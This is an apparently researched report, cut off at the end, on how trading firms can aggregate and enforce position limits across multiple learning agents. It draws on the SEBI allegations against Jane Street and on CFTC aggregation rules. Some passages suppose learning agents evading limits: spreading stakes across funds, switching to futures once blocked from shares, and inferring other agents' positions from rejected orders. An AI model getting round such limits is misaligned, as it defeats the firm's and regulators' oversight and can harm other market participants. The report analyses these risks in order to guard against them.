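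Holding opposite positions in separate accounts can also shift losses to others, because an account can't lose more than the collateral in it. If the price moves far enough, a trader who is long in one account and short in another keeps the whole gain in the winning account, while somebody else has to cover part of the loss in the losing one.

Arkham, a firm that analyses blockchain records, reported that in March 2025 one trader opened three accounts within minutes on the exchange Hyperliquid to trade futures on JELLY, a small, thinly traded token. Two accounts were long by about $4 million together, and the third was short by about the same amount. The token's price then rose several-fold and the short account ran out of collateral, so a fund that pooled users' money had to take over its position. The fund's paper loss passed $10 million. The validators, who run the computers behind the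 exchange, then voted to close the contract. It settled at a price far below the market, which wiped out the fund's loss but also took profits from traders on the other side.

A $1 million cap per account would only have meant opening more accounts. A cap on the net position would also have failed, even with a perfect record of who owned each account, because the net position was roughly zero while the gross position was about $8 million. Hyperliquid afterwards linked its cap on the total size of each futures market to the value of the underlying token. Such a cap counts every open contract, whoever holds it, so using more addresses does not get round it. But one trader can use up most of the cap and leave little room for anyone else.

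### Several agents with separate allowances

A firm that runs several agents has none of these difficulties with identity, and yet its total can still grow as if the agents belonged to strangers. Suppose twelve agents each have an allowance of 10,000 shares and normally hold positions, long or short, with a standard deviation σ of 5,000 shares. How far the firm's total typically strays from zero depends on how strongly the agents' positions move together. If ρ is the average correlation between two agents, the standard deviation of the total is

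σ·√(n·(1 + (n − 1)·ρ)).

If the agents' positions are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), this is about 17,300 shares, because some agents' purchases offset others' sales. At a correlation of 0.5 it is about 44,200, and if all the agents follow the same signal exactly (ρ = 1) it is 60,000. The individual positions look the same in all three cases, so a manager who reviews the agents one at a time can't tell which case applies. The firm can find out by recording the total every minute and comparing its standard deviation with the formula.

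Agents can be correlated without exchanging messages if they are copies of one trained policy, learned from the same data, or use the same forecast from an outside supplier. Agents that normally disagree can still trade the same way when a signal is unusually strong, which is when a large combined total does the most harm. A correlation averaged over quiet months may therefore be too low for those periods.

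The agents can also influence one another through the price. Suppose each agent buys b shares for every cent the price rises, and each share bought raises the price by λ cents. If the price rises by one cent for some outside reason, the n agents buy n·b shares between them, which adds another r = n·λ·b cents. They respond to that rise too, and the whole chain comes to

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r) cents, provided r is less than 1.

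If λ·b is 0.07, an agent tested alone turns a one-cent rise into 1.08 cents, a barely noticeable difference. Twelve such agents turn it into 6.25 cents. With fifteen, r is 1.05, so each round of buying is larger than the last, and in this model the buying stops only when every agent has reached its allowance. Other traders would normally sell into such a rise and dampen it, so these exact figures shouldn't be taken as forecasts. But tests of single agents can miss the effect, and a firm has to simulate all its agents in one market to find it.

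A disciplinary case at COMEX, a New York metals exchange, gives some idea of how orders from different people combine. According to a notice from CME Group, which owns COMEX, an exchange panel charged that three traders repeatedly placed orders on the same side of the market within the same minute in 2015 and 2016. Each order was for at least 100 contracts, and the orders significantly affected prices when they were filled. The panel alleged that the traders were coordinating, which matters for their guilt, but the same orders at the same times would have moved the price even if the traders had acted independently.

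Agents that disagree create a smaller problem for the firm, because one agent's buy order may trade against another's sell order. The Chinese exchange's notice describes a service that rejects an order if it would trade against another order from the same client. The service compares client numbers, so it can't block trades between two agents that use different companies in the same group.

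## Reaching the same price through related instruments

A firm with a complete list of its accounts still has to decide what to add up, because its agents can influence a share's price without trading the share. They can buy a future on it, sell options on it, or trade an index that includes it. The firm can add up shares across exchanges directly, but it has to choose a conversion rate before it can add options to shares.

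The usual rate reflects exposure, which is how much the firm gains or loses when the price moves. A firm that worries about its own effect on the price needs a rate based on how far each trade pushes the price, because a trader's positions can cancel out in exposure even when the trades that built them pushed the price a long way.

### Counting options as futures

An option's delta is the change in its value when the price of the underlying asset rises by one unit. A call option on a share, which gives the right to buy it, might have a delta of 0.5 and would then gain 50 cents when the share rises by a dollar. A put option, which gives the right to sell, has a negative delta because it gains when the price falls. A future has a delta of about 1.

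A firm converts options to equivalent futures by multiplying the number of options by their delta and by their contract size relative to the future. If the contract sizes are equal, 2,000 calls with a delta of 0.5 are equivalent to 1,000 futures. Selling reverses the sign, so selling calls creates a short position, as does buying puts.

Delta changes with the share price. If the share rises and the delta of those calls goes from 0.5 to 0.6, the position grows to the equivalent of 1,200 futures, so an agent at its limit can exceed it without trading. CME Group, whose exchanges apply position limits to futures-equivalent totals, allows for this. A position with options that exceeds the limit at the close on that day's deltas is not a violation if it is within the limit on the previous day's deltas.

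That works well for options with months to run. But in an option's last hour, a small price move past the strike (the price at which the holder may buy or sell) can raise a call's delta from nearly 0 to nearly 1. A firm that trades on expiry days therefore has to recalculate delta throughout the day.

### Exchange conversion tables

CME Group also publishes tables for converting related contracts into a common base contract. Each entry names the base contract and gives the conversion ratio. Some contracts count towards two base contracts, positively towards the first and negatively towards the second. A contract on the difference between two prices would naturally work this way, because its holder gains when the first price rises and loses when the second does.

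Here is an invented portfolio, with made-up ratios, for two base contracts A and B:

| Holding | Ratio or delta | Counts towards A | Counts towards B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 futures on A | 1 | +1,000 | 0 |
| 2,000 quarter-size swaps on A | 0.25 | +500 | 0 |
| 300 contracts on the price of A minus the price of B | 1 and −1 | +300 | −300 |
| 2,000 calls on A | 0.5 | +1,000 | 0 |
| Total | | +2,800 | −300 |

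If the limit is 2,000 contracts in A, each of these holdings is acceptable by itself, but the total is 40% too high.

A ratio that only reflects contract size never goes out of date. The trouble starts when a firm offsets positions in different assets, such as the shares of two banks, because the ratio then depends on how closely their prices move together. Suppose A and B each typically move by $1 a day, and the firm is long 1,000 units of A and short 1,000 of B. At a fixed ratio of 1, its net position is zero. Its typical daily gain or loss is

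1,000·√(2 − 2ρ) dollars,

where ρ is the correlation between the two prices. At a correlation of 0.9 this is $447. If the correlation drops to 0.3 it is $1,183, which is more than the firm would risk by holding A alone, and the net position is still zero.

Correlations can also rise. Two long positions of 1,000 units have a typical daily gain or loss of $1,414 when the prices are unrelated and $1,949 when the correlation is 0.9. A table drawn up in quiet times might not add the two positions together. The firm can update its ratios only from past prices, so a prudent firm would give only partial credit for offsets between different assets, for instance by subtracting half of a short position from a long one.

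### How a trade in one instrument moves another

Buying one instrument can raise the price of another, mainly through the kind of arbitrage that linked NYMEX and ICE. This is called cross-impact. If impact is proportional to quantity, a single equation covers any number of instruments:

Δp = Λq.

Here q lists the net quantity bought in each instrument and Δp lists the resulting price changes. Each entry Λᵢⱼ of the matrix Λ is the change in instrument i's price per unit of instrument j bought. The entries with i = j are ordinary price impact and the rest are cross-impact. Treating impact as proportional to quantity is a simplification, as the square-root law shows.

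Take a basket of bank shares (S) and options on an index of the same shares (O). Quantities are in billions of rupees, with options converted by delta, and price changes are in basis points. For options, the "price" is the index level that option prices imply. Suppose the matrix has these values, chosen for illustration:

| | Per ₹1bn of shares bought | Per ₹1bn of options bought |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share prices | 1 | 0.1 |
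| Change in the index level implied by options | 0.8 | 0.15 |

Suppose a trader buys ₹10bn of shares and sells ₹10bn of options. Each ₹1bn of shares bought raises share prices by 1 basis point, and each ₹1bn of options sold lowers them by 0.1, so share prices rise by 1 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 9 basis points. The same trades raise the level implied by options by 0.8 and lower it by 0.15 per ₹1bn, so it rises by 0.8 × 10 − 0.15 × 10 = 6.5 basis points. Both prices rise even though the trader's net delta is zero.

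₹1bn of option delta counts as much as ₹1bn of shares when the firm adds up its exposures, but only a tenth as much when it adds up its pressure on share prices. The firm therefore needs two totals, each with its own weights.

### When the combination is profitable

The trader in the example can also make money by reversing the trades. Suppose the trader buys q of shares, sells Q of options, sells the shares again and finally buys back the options. The effect of each instrument on its own price cancels out over the round trip, which leaves only the cross-impact terms. By the time the trader sells the shares, the option sales have lowered their price by Λ_SO·Q, so the shares lose Λ_SO·q·Q. The option sales took place after the share purchases had raised option prices by Λ_OS·q, so the options gain Λ_OS·q·Q. The total profit is

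q·Q·(Λ_OS − Λ_SO).

With ₹10bn on each side, the trader loses ₹1 million on the shares and makes ₹8 million on the options, for a profit of ₹7 million before fees. Selling ₹70bn of options instead raises the profit to ₹49 million. If the two cross-impact entries are equal, the profit is zero and fees turn it into a loss. The strategy therefore depends on share trades moving option prices more than equally large option trades move share prices.

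A firm that wants to know whether its markets have this property has to estimate the matrix, which grows quickly with the number of instruments. Twelve shares, a future on each and an index future make 25 instruments and 625 entries. Assuming that the matrix is symmetric cuts the number to 325, but it also rules out the profit the firm is checking for.

Whether learning agents would find such a strategy depends partly on how the firm rewards them. If one agent trades shares, another trades options, and the firm rewards each for its own profit, the share agent loses money on these purchases and learns to avoid them. If the firm rewards both for its total profit, training favours the purchases. The benchmark manipulator that Shearer and Rauterberg simulated accepted a loss in one market for the same reason.

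### Net limits, gross limits and limits on each leg

A limit on net delta would not stop the trader in the example when the price pressure is greatest, because the share purchases and option sales offset each other. Net delta grows only later, as the trader sells the shares while still holding the options. If the options are about to expire, that exposure may last only minutes.

A gross limit could catch the trader, whose gross position is ₹20bn and stays high while both legs (the two parts of the combined position) are open. But market makers also have large gross positions with little net risk, because they hedge most of what they buy and sell. A gross limit tight enough to prevent the price pressure could drive them out of the market.

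Separate limits on each leg fit the problem better. The profit in the model is proportional to q times Q, so halving either the largest permitted share purchase or the largest permitted option position halves the possible gain. The firm can set the share limit based on what the share market can absorb and the option limit based on the loss it can afford. The share limit should apply to the quantity traded over a rolling window as well as to the position, since a trader who buys in the morning and sells in the afternoon holds no shares at the end of the day.

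### The allegations against Jane Street

India's securities regulator, SEBI, alleges that Jane Street combined shares, futures and options to move an index and profit from the result. The National Stock Exchange of India's circular *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) reproduces the interim order of 3 July 2025 in full. SEBI issued the order without first giving the firm a hearing, and the findings are provisional. Jane Street denies manipulation.

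The order covers four entities: two Indian companies, one company in Singapore and one in Hong Kong. Its main example is 17 January 2024, when weekly options on the Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares, were about to expire. The index had opened 3.2% lower, which press reports attributed to disappointing results from HDFC Bank. These are SEBI's figures for the group's trading that day, converted from crore (tens of millions) of rupees:

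| | Bank shares and futures | Bank Nifty options, by delta |
|---|---|---|
| 9:15 to 11:47 | Bought ₹43.7bn | Short position grew from ₹73bn to ₹394bn |
| 11:49 to 15:30 | Sold ₹53.7bn | Short position peaked at ₹466bn around 13:53, then shrank |
| Result for the day | Lost ₹0.62bn | Gained ₹7.35bn |

SEBI's theory is that the morning purchases held up the index, so that the group could sell calls at high prices and buy puts at low ones, and that the afternoon sales then pushed the index down. The group accounted for between 15% and 25% of the morning's trading in nearly every bank share. Measured by delta, option trading that day was 353 times the turnover in the 12 shares. About 1.6 million participants traded the options, while fewer than 5,000 traded all three of the index's top shares. Most option traders were therefore taking their prices from an index set by trading in a much smaller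 market.

Because of the difference in size, a small fall in the index would have covered the group's whole ₹0.62bn loss on shares and futures. The group added ₹321bn to its short option position in the morning, so a fall of 0.19%, or about 90 points, would have been enough.

The new option position was 7.3 times the purchases of shares and futures, so the positions did not cancel out and would have far exceeded a limit on net delta across all instruments. A limit on shares alone, or on positions at the end of the day, would have been much less useful.

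### How strong the evidence is

To show that the group pushed prices up, SEBI compared the price of each of the group's trades with that of the trade before it and added up the differences. The group's trades in ICICI Bank shares came to plus ₹1,653 and everybody else's to minus ₹1,659, while the share price fell by ₹6.45. Weighted across the index, the group's contribution in the morning was about 49,000 points, more than the level of the index.

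Those sums are good evidence that Jane Street bought aggressively, but they can't be estimates of how far it moved the index. A buyer who accepts the lowest offer raises the last price by a fraction of a rupee, and the next seller lowers it again. Over tens of thousands of trades, the increases add up to an absurd total even though sales reverse them.

SEBI also points to the first eight minutes, when the group bought ₹5.7bn of the six largest shares and their futures, and the index rose by about 600 points. About 240 of those points came in the first minute, when, by SEBI's measure, other traders contributed ₹16.60 to the price of HDFC Bank, the most heavily traded of the six shares, and the group contributed ₹1.15. But in the next two minutes, the group's contribution was positive in all six shares and other traders' contribution was negative.

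The square-root law gives a rough alternative estimate. The morning purchases were 6% of the day's turnover in the 12 shares and their futures. If daily volatility was 1.5%, the expected impact is 0.37%, or about 170 points. That is enough to cover the loss on shares, but on ₹321bn of options it is worth at most ₹1.2bn, a sixth of the day's option profit. Volatility was probably higher than usual that day, and doubling it would double the estimate. Even then, most of the profit would have come from something else, such as a fall in the index that would have happened anyway.

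The ₹4,843 crore (₹48.4bn, or roughly $550 million) in alleged unlawful gains is the group's whole profit on index options over 21 days, not just the part that its price impact produced. SEBI refused to subtract the group's losses on shares and futures, which it regards as a cost of the scheme, but those losses came to only about 4% of the total.

SEBI found most of the days by taking the group's 30 most profitable days in Bank Nifty options and picking out the expiry days when the trading looked suspicious. It says in the order that profits are not evidence of wrongdoing. But days chosen this way will tend to be days when the index moved in the group's favour, whatever the reason.

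The alleged pattern was simpler on six of the 21 days, when the group traded heavily towards the close without first trading in the opposite direction. On 10 July 2024, for example, it sold ₹28bn of bank shares and futures in the last hour, while its short option position grew from ₹272bn to ₹442bn.

### Dividing the trades between entities and instruments

Indian rules require foreign portfolio investors to settle their share trades by delivery, so they can't buy a share and sell it on the same day. The Singapore and Hong Kong companies were subject to this rule and took large positions in futures and options. One of the Indian companies, JSI Investments, bought and sold shares within the same day and lost money on these trades. According to the order, setting up this company appears to have let the group "get around" the prohibition without breaking the rules for foreign investors.

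If SEBI is right, this is circumvention in the strict sense, because each company followed the rules that applied to it while the group did what its foreign members could not. But the first Indian company dates from December 2020, well before the trades, and a local company is an ordinary way to trade in a foreign market. It also had a substantial options business of its own, making ₹43.9bn from index options between January 2023 and March 2025 and losing ₹2.9bn on shares. The second Indian company was only created in September 2024, so it can't have taken part on any of the 18 days before then.

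SEBI also alleges that the group changed instruments after a warning. In February 2025 the National Stock Exchange, on SEBI's instructions, wrote to Jane Street advising it to avoid large option positions combined with short-lived trading in the underlying shares. On 15 May 2025 the group bought ₹49bn of futures on individual shares and ₹25bn of index futures, but no shares, in the last two hours of trading, and its option position swung from ₹171bn short to ₹383bn long. SEBI interprets this as an attempt to appear compliant.

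The exchange's letter had mentioned futures as well as shares, so switching to futures would not have complied with it. The price evidence for May is also weaker. The group made 23% of the purchases of futures on Bharti Airtel, a telephone company, but by SEBI's measure its trades lowered the futures price. Still, a learning agent could easily take the route described in the allegation, since futures are the closest substitute for shares that a mask has blocked it from trading.

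### Jane Street's defence

In August 2024 Jane Street told SEBI that the trades were meant to "remove unwanted delta" or "manage overall delta". Buying shares reduces the risk of a short option position, and index arbitrage produces the same pair of trades. Buying a put and selling a call at the same strike is equivalent to selling the index at that price. If options imply an index level of 47,100 while the shares can be bought at prices that imply 47,050, an arbitrageur can buy the shares, sell the index through options and lock in a profit of 50 points.

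The two legs of an arbitrage should be about the same size, and Jane Street's were not. Part of the position could still have been arbitrage or hedging, and the rest a bearish bet, which is legal in itself. The timing after 11:47 is harder to explain as a hedge, because the short option position grew by another ₹72bn before its peak while the group was already selling the shares that would have offset it. Testing the arbitrage explanation for the morning would require checking whether options were expensive relative to the shares when the group traded.

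Jane Street also relies on two earlier reviews, one by the exchange in November 2024 and one by SEBI's own surveillance department a month later. The firm's lawyer told the Securities Appellate Tribunal that neither had found evidence of manipulation in 48 of the 53 periods examined, according to The New Indian Express. Mint reports that both reviews recommended against further action. But they covered January 2023 to April 2024, and nine of the 21 days in the order came later. The reviews may also have found something in the other five periods.

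The tribunal case has so far been about access to documents, not whether Jane Street manipulated the index. The firm again denied manipulation there in October 2026 (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). It wants SEBI's correspondence with the exchange and the order and trade logs, including times, prices and counterparties. SEBI argues that it has already handed over everything it relied on, and that the counterparties are irrelevant because it does not accuse them of collusion. Tiwari's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that the tribunal reserved its decision on 21 October 2026, and that SEBI had lifted its trading ban once the firm deposited the disputed sum in escrow.

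### India's limits on index options

SEBI has since introduced limits on index options during the trading day. Global Trading's *SEBI caps positions at a tenth of Jane Street’s trades* (2025) sets out the figures, all of them in futures equivalents:

| | Net position | Gross position |
|---|---|---|
| During the day | ₹50bn | ₹100bn on each side |
| At the end of the day | ₹15bn | ₹100bn |

The net limit during the day is about an eighth of the position that SEBI attributes to Jane Street at 11:47 on 17 January 2024. The higher gross limit leaves room for market makers.

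Exchanges check the limits during the day with at least four snapshots at random times, including one between 14:45 and 15:30. If the other three fall at random in the five and a half hours before 14:45, they will catch a breach lasting two and a half hours about 84% of the time and one lasting half an hour about 25% of the time. A firm that limits its own agents can check the total before every order, so it shouldn't rely on random snapshots.

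A limit on options weakens the motive for the alleged strategy. With ₹321bn of new options, a 0.19% fall in the index would have covered the loss on shares and futures. With ₹50bn, the index would have had to fall by 1.2% to cover the same loss.

But the limits apply only to index options, so a trader can add exposure through index futures, where trading members have a separate limit of ₹75bn or 15% of all open contracts, whichever is higher. With ₹50bn in options and ₹75bn in futures, a trader needs the index to fall only 0.5% to cover the same loss. The limits also exclude trades in the shares themselves, which SEBI accuses Jane Street of using to move the index. An agent that bought ₹43.7bn of bank shares in a morning because of a faulty signal would put the same pressure on the index without holding any options.

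Delta also doesn't show how much a position could grow if the price moved. In the first eight minutes of 17 January, when the index was near 47,000, the group bought 216,555 calls with a strike of 51,000. SEBI's table lists their delta as zero. That is reasonable while the index stays near that level, but a sharp rise could turn options like these into a large position within minutes. For example, 10,000 options with a delta of 0.02 count as 200 futures, but they would count as 5,000 if a price jump raised the delta to 0.5. A firm can allow for this by recalculating its total for several assumed price moves, such as 2% and 5% in each direction, and applying the limit to the largest result.

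Global Trading describes the ₹50bn limit as applying to each entity. If exchanges applied it to Jane Street's four entities separately, the group could hold ₹200bn in the same direction.

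## Which accounts and agents should count as one trader

Whether a group like Jane Street's gets one allowance or four depends on which of its accounts and companies count as one trader. One of the more detailed public rules on this is 17 CFR 150.4, part of the CFTC's regulations on commodity position limits. A firm can use the rule's tests to decide which agents belong under one cap, although the rule contains nothing about learning agents.

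### The tests in the US rule

*Limits on Positions*, in the government's online text of the regulations (the eCFR), requires traders to add up the positions in every account whose trading they control, directly or indirectly. The name on the account makes no difference, so this test would cover borrowed accounts like Yishidun's.

Traders must also count the whole position of any account in which they have an ownership or equity interest of 10% or more, even if somebody else decides the trades. For example, a company that owns 10% of a trading firm with 800 corn contracts adds all 800 to its own total. It would add none if it owned 9.9% and had no control over the firm's trading.

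People who act together under an agreement count as one person, and the agreement can be implied. A rule like this might have covered Salomon Brothers' dealings with two funds in May 1991, if investigators could show that the parties had an understanding.

Under the remaining test, anyone who holds or controls positions in more than one account or pool (a fund that combines several investors' money) with "substantially identical trading strategies" must add up those positions in proportion to their share. For example, an investor who owns 5% of each of two such funds, each holding 20,000 contracts, must count 1,000 contracts from each fund. This requirement overrides the rule's exemptions, so an investor can't avoid it by showing that the funds' managers work independently. The regulations don't define "substantially identical".

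All of these tests add up positions rather than trades. CME Group's *Position Limits and Accountability Levels* (2025) says that unfilled orders don't count towards its limits, but that a position that exceeds a limit for a few minutes during the day is a violation. Two agents that buy and sell all day but never hold a large position can therefore stay within the limit however far they move the price.

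### When owners and managers can count separately

A company that owns 10% or more of another doesn't have to add their positions together if the two trade independently. Neither may know the other's trading decisions, and they must use "separately developed and independent trading systems". They can't share employees who control trading, and their risk systems must not reveal one company's trades to the people who control the other's. They also need separate physical locations and written procedures that keep their trading information separate. FIA's *Little News is Good News* (2026), a set of webinar slides, recommends regular staff training and firewalls that stop one company's traders from logging in to the other's systems.

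Another exemption covers client money that a financial institution entrusts to a separate manager. The institution must be an "eligible entity", such as a bank, an insurer or the operator of a commodity fund. It doesn't have to count client positions if an "independent account controller" makes the trading decisions without day-to-day direction from the institution. The controller has to trade independently of the institution and of its other controllers, and can't know what the other controllers decide. Most controllers also need a CFTC registration. If the controller belongs to the same group as the institution, the two need separate premises and must develop and market their trading systems separately.

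Suppose a bank is long 30,000 December corn contracts, and two outside managers are long 40,000 and 50,000 for its clients. The positions total 120,000 contracts, more than twice the single-month limit of 57,800 that CME Group gives for corn. With the exemption, the bank and the two managers each count separately, so all three comply. The exemption doesn't cover physically settled contracts in the spot month, and each controller's own total must stay within the limit.

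This exemption covers only client positions, so a firm that trades only its own money can't use it. A software agent can't serve as the controller, because the controller must be a legal person.

### The relief of July 2025

CFTC staff have not enforced the rule in full since 2017. In a series of no-action letters, they have agreed not to recommend enforcement against firms that meet certain conditions. They issued the latest, Letter 25-21, on 18 July 2025. An earlier letter, the CFTC's *Extension of No-Action Relief from Certain Position Aggregation Requirements* (2022), sets out the terms in full. Ropes & Gray's *Welcome Relief CFTC Staff Extends No-Action Relief on Position Aggregation Requirements* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes how the 2025 letter continued them.

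Much of the relief concerns paperwork. The rule requires firms to file a notice when they use certain exemptions. Under the letters, they need to file only if the CFTC or an exchange asks, and then within five business days and only for the accounts in question. The companies may also know about each other's trading as long as it isn't in derivatives, so a gas company may know about its subsidiary's purchases of physical gas. Some advisers who are exempt from registration can act as account controllers.

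The most important change for learning agents affects accounts with substantially identical strategies. Staff won't act against a person who fails to add together the positions in these accounts, unless that person holds or controls the positions "in order to willfully circumvent" the limits. The exception for wilful conduct applies only to this part of the relief, and the tests of control, ownership and agreement still apply whatever a firm intended. SIFMA AMG (2017), a trade group for asset managers, asked for relief from the identical-strategies test in July 2017, and staff granted it the next month in wording close to the request. The rule had taken effect in February, so the test applied without relief for less than six months.

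Earlier letters had expiry dates, but Letter 25-21 lasts until firms have to comply with a new CFTC rule on the subject. In March 2026, FIA reported that it had asked the CFTC to write the relief into the regulations. The CFTC's *Agency Information Collection Activities Under OMB Review* (2026), a Federal Register notice of 1 May, confirmed that the letter still applied. On 6 August, the regulations still contained the identical-strategies test. Firms therefore have a legal duty that CFTC staff do not enforce, and staff can still change or withdraw the relief.

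### Why wilfulness is a poor test for a learning agent

FIA and CME Group both describe exceeding a position limit as a strict liability offence, which means traders are responsible whatever their intent. In September 2025 the exchange ICE fined a trading firm $20,000 for exceeding its permitted position during the day, and also took the $6,729 profit. Under the staff relief, however, intent can determine which positions count toward the total.

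Suppose a firm uses a learning agent to choose investments, and the agent takes a 9% stake in each of twenty outside funds. All twenty trade with copies of one model, and each is long 5,000 contracts. The firm controls none of the funds and owns less than 10% of each, so only the identical-strategies test applies. Under the rule as written, the firm must count its share of the funds' positions, which comes to 9,000 contracts, but under the relief it counts none unless it holds the stakes to get round the limit.

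The agent was rewarded for the return on its investments. Nobody told it about position limits, and it may have no representation of them for an investigator to find. A human trader can leave evidence of purpose, like Brian Hunter's message about the lack of expiration limits on ICE. The agent's choices are also hard to interpret, because trading costs alone can lead an agent to spread its purchases. The firm could test whether the limit caused the spreading by retraining the agent in a simulation without the limit. If the agent then chose one fund instead of twenty, the limit was probably the cause, but that wouldn't show that anyone wanted the agent to spread its purchases.

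The people who run the agent can act wilfully. If a risk manager sees a report of the 9,000 contracts, recognises the problem and leaves the agent running, a regulator has a much better case. Unfortunately, this gives firms a reason not to compile such reports, because a firm that never adds up its stakes has less to explain.

The wilfulness test makes more sense for ordinary investors than for firms that deploy trading agents. When the CFTC proposed the identical-strategies rule, asset managers objected that it was vague and would apply even to investors who neither control the funds nor know their trades. Such investors can't reduce a fund's position. A firm can retrain or stop its own agents, so it needs that protection much less. For its internal caps, it should aggregate agents that run the same model, regardless of intent.

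The regulations also rely on wilfulness for related instruments. Commodity index contracts normally fall outside the federal limits, but they count if a trader uses them to "willfully circumvent or evade" those limits. An agent that moves from a capped future into an index contract only because its orders go through there raises the same problem.

### Actual control and independent trading units

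Chinese futures exchanges group accounts by actual control, which roughly means the power to decide another account's trades. They therefore don't have to establish why the accounts trade alike. The China Financial Futures Exchange includes orders and trades in its totals, so they also cover bursts of activity that the US totals leave out. For a learning agent, the natural controller is whoever can retrain it, change its reward or switch it off. A firm knows who controls its own agents, but an exchange may have to investigate.

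By contrast, Regulation SHO, the SEC's rules on short selling, lets a single firm divide itself into separate trading units. A broker must mark each sale of shares as long or short, normally based on the whole firm's net position. Rule 200(f) allows it to use the net position of an independent trading unit instead. The firm needs a written plan that identifies each unit and its trading objective, and each unit must determine its own net position at the time of every sale. Traders may belong to only one unit at a time, must pursue that unit's objective, and can't coordinate their strategy with other units.

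If one unit is long 10,000 shares and another is short 8,000, the firm as a whole is long only 2,000. The first unit can sell 5,000 shares and mark them all as long, but under the firm-wide calculation at most 2,000 would qualify. The rule determines how a broker labels its sales and doesn't cap anything. Two units can meet every condition and still push a price in the same direction.

### Four pairs of agents

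No regulator is known to have applied these rules to a pair of learning agents. The analysis below is original and based on the rules' wording, so it is not settled law.

Suppose a firm has four pairs of trading agents. The agents in the first pair have the same weights (the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts) but trade in separate accounts. The agents in the second pair have different weights, but training rewards both for their combined profit. The agents in the third pair use the same model from an outside vendor but are run by separate desks. The agents in the fourth pair have no link, but their trades are highly correlated.

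If all the agents trade in the firm's own name, the tests of control and ownership combine them into one total, and so does the Chinese test of actual control. It doesn't matter who built the agents or how they learned.

If the firm places the two agents in separate companies that it owns, the ownership test still covers every pair, but the exemption for independent companies could apply to some of them. In the last column of the table, the firm is instead a broker that has both agents in one company and wants to treat them as separate units under Regulation SHO.

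| Pair | Exemption for independent companies | Identical-strategies test, as written | Separate units under Regulation SHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights, separate accounts | Not available | Applies | Not allowed |
| Different weights, shared reward | Probably not available | Probably doesn't apply | Not allowed |
| Same vendor model, separate desks | Doubtful | Depends on how far each desk adapts the model | Probably allowed |
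| No link, correlated trades | Available | Probably doesn't apply | Allowed |

Two copies of a network with the same weights are not separately developed systems, so the companies can't use the exemption. They must add up their positions even though staff no longer enforce the identical-strategies test. Separate offices would not help, because the copies respond alike to the same prices without communicating. Under Regulation SHO, a network used by two units resembles a trader who belongs to both.

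When two companies train their trading agents on pooled profits, the agents may still use different strategies, with one buying shares while the other sells options. But training adjusts each agent according to the other's results, which makes it hard to call them independent. The agreement test also fits this case well, although it applies to persons rather than software. Managers at the two companies must have agreed to pool the profits for training, and a regulator could treat that as an understanding between the companies.

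The tests disagree most about two desks that use the same vendor's model. If the desks never communicate, they should satisfy Regulation SHO, but one developer built both trading systems, so a strict reading of "separately developed" would rule out the CFTC exemption. The desks have a better case for the exemption if each retrains the model on its own data and sets its own objective. Even then, a vendor update could suddenly change both agents in the same way. A regulator might also ask whether the vendor controls the trading, especially if the model's orders go to the market without a decision by either desk.

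**Correlated trades.** Agents with no link to each other can meet every condition for independence and still make similar trades. High correlation is some evidence that their strategies are identical, but two different strategies can also produce similar trades for months. When they do, they affect the market almost as two copies of one strategy would. At a correlation of 0.9, the earlier formula gives the agents' combined position a standard deviation about 97% as large as that of two identical agents.

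The legal tests depend mostly on why two accounts trade alike, but that reason makes little difference to the price. A firm that wants to limit its price impact should therefore put all four pairs under one cap.

### The case against counting everyone together

Industry groups have long argued that ownership alone shouldn't make two companies one trader. They told the CFTC that a passive investor who doesn't control the trading is unlikely to build an unduly large position through several accounts. In *Aggregation of Positions* (2016), which explains the current rule, the CFTC replied that the law covers ownership as well as control. The agency had previously considered a general exemption for passive investors but preferred to add narrow exemptions one at a time. According to SIFMA AMG, panellists at a CFTC roundtable faced the question of how a test of control could fit the wording of the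 law.

In 2013, the CFTC proposed that anyone who owned more than half of a company should have to apply case by case to keep the company's positions separate from their own, because majority ownership suggests control. The final rule dropped this requirement, so even a parent that owns all of a subsidiary can use the exemption if the two meet the conditions for independence. Owners still have to prove independence once their stake reaches 10%, the threshold the CFTC codified in 1979.

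The other main objection is cost. In *No-Action Relief from Certain Position Aggregation Requirements under Commission Regulation 150.4* (2025), the request that led to Letter 25-21, the trade groups FIA, MFA and SIFMA AMG predicted substantial extra costs without the relief and "no discernible benefit" to the CFTC. They said the expansion of federal limits to energy and metals in 2022, and to equivalent swaps in 2023, had made the relief more important. MFA, which represents hedge funds and other asset managers, pointed to the work of tracking positions across affiliates.

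The request did not estimate these costs. The CFTC's notice of May 2026 estimates that 776 respondents each spend about 15 hours a year on all the paperwork under its position limit rules, or 11,748 hours in total. It describes the aggregation part as hypothetical, because firms don't file those reports. The estimate also leaves out the cost of building systems that add up positions, which is probably the larger expense.

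The missing reports also weaken the claim that the relief does no harm. In 2022, CFTC staff planned to evaluate whether the relief was hindering their surveillance. In 2025, the trade groups told them that, to the best of their knowledge, it had worked as intended. But without routine notices, the CFTC has no regular record of which companies count their positions separately. Exchanges know more, since CME Group requires a filing from firms that use an exemption from its own limits.

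Broad aggregation also makes unrelated strategies compete for one allowance. Suppose each agent's position follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5,000 shares, and the cap is 10,000. One agent alone would exceed the cap about 5% of the time. If two unrelated agents shared the cap, their net total would exceed it about 16% of the time, and with twelve agents it would do so about 56% of the time. This is a drawback when the cap is a legal limit, because the limit doesn't grow when a firm adds a strategy. If the cap reflects how much the market can absorb, however, the firm needs the restriction, because adding strategies doesn't increase that amount.

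Sharing a cap can also reveal information that the desks are supposed to keep from each other. The CFTC's exemption doesn't forbid a central risk team from seeing both companies' positions, provided the traders don't see them. But suppose two agents share a cap of 10,000 shares, and one of them holds nothing and tries to buy 4,000. If the system rejects the order, the other agent must hold more than 6,000. An agent that trains on its rejected orders could learn to use that information, and the two companies might then no longer count as independent. The firm can avoid this by giving each agent a fixed part of the cap, so that a rejection reveals only the agent's own total. However, one agent may then use up its part while much of another's is unused.

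## Computing and enforcing one firm-wide limit in real time

There are four ways to enforce a firm-wide limit: giving each agent a fixed part of the cap, checking every order centrally, moving sub-limits to where the firm needs them, and sending a stop command after the trades happen. For any of these, the firm first has to decide exactly what to add up.

### The total to compute

A position limit needs two figures, because the firm's unfilled buy and sell orders may not all fill. Let hⱼ be the firm's holding of instrument j over all agents, accounts and venues, with short holdings negative. Let bⱼ and sⱼ be the quantities in its unfilled buy and sell orders, and let wⱼ be the weight that converts instrument j into a common unit, such as its delta. The highest and lowest positions the firm could reach are

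highest = Σ wⱼ(hⱼ + bⱼ),

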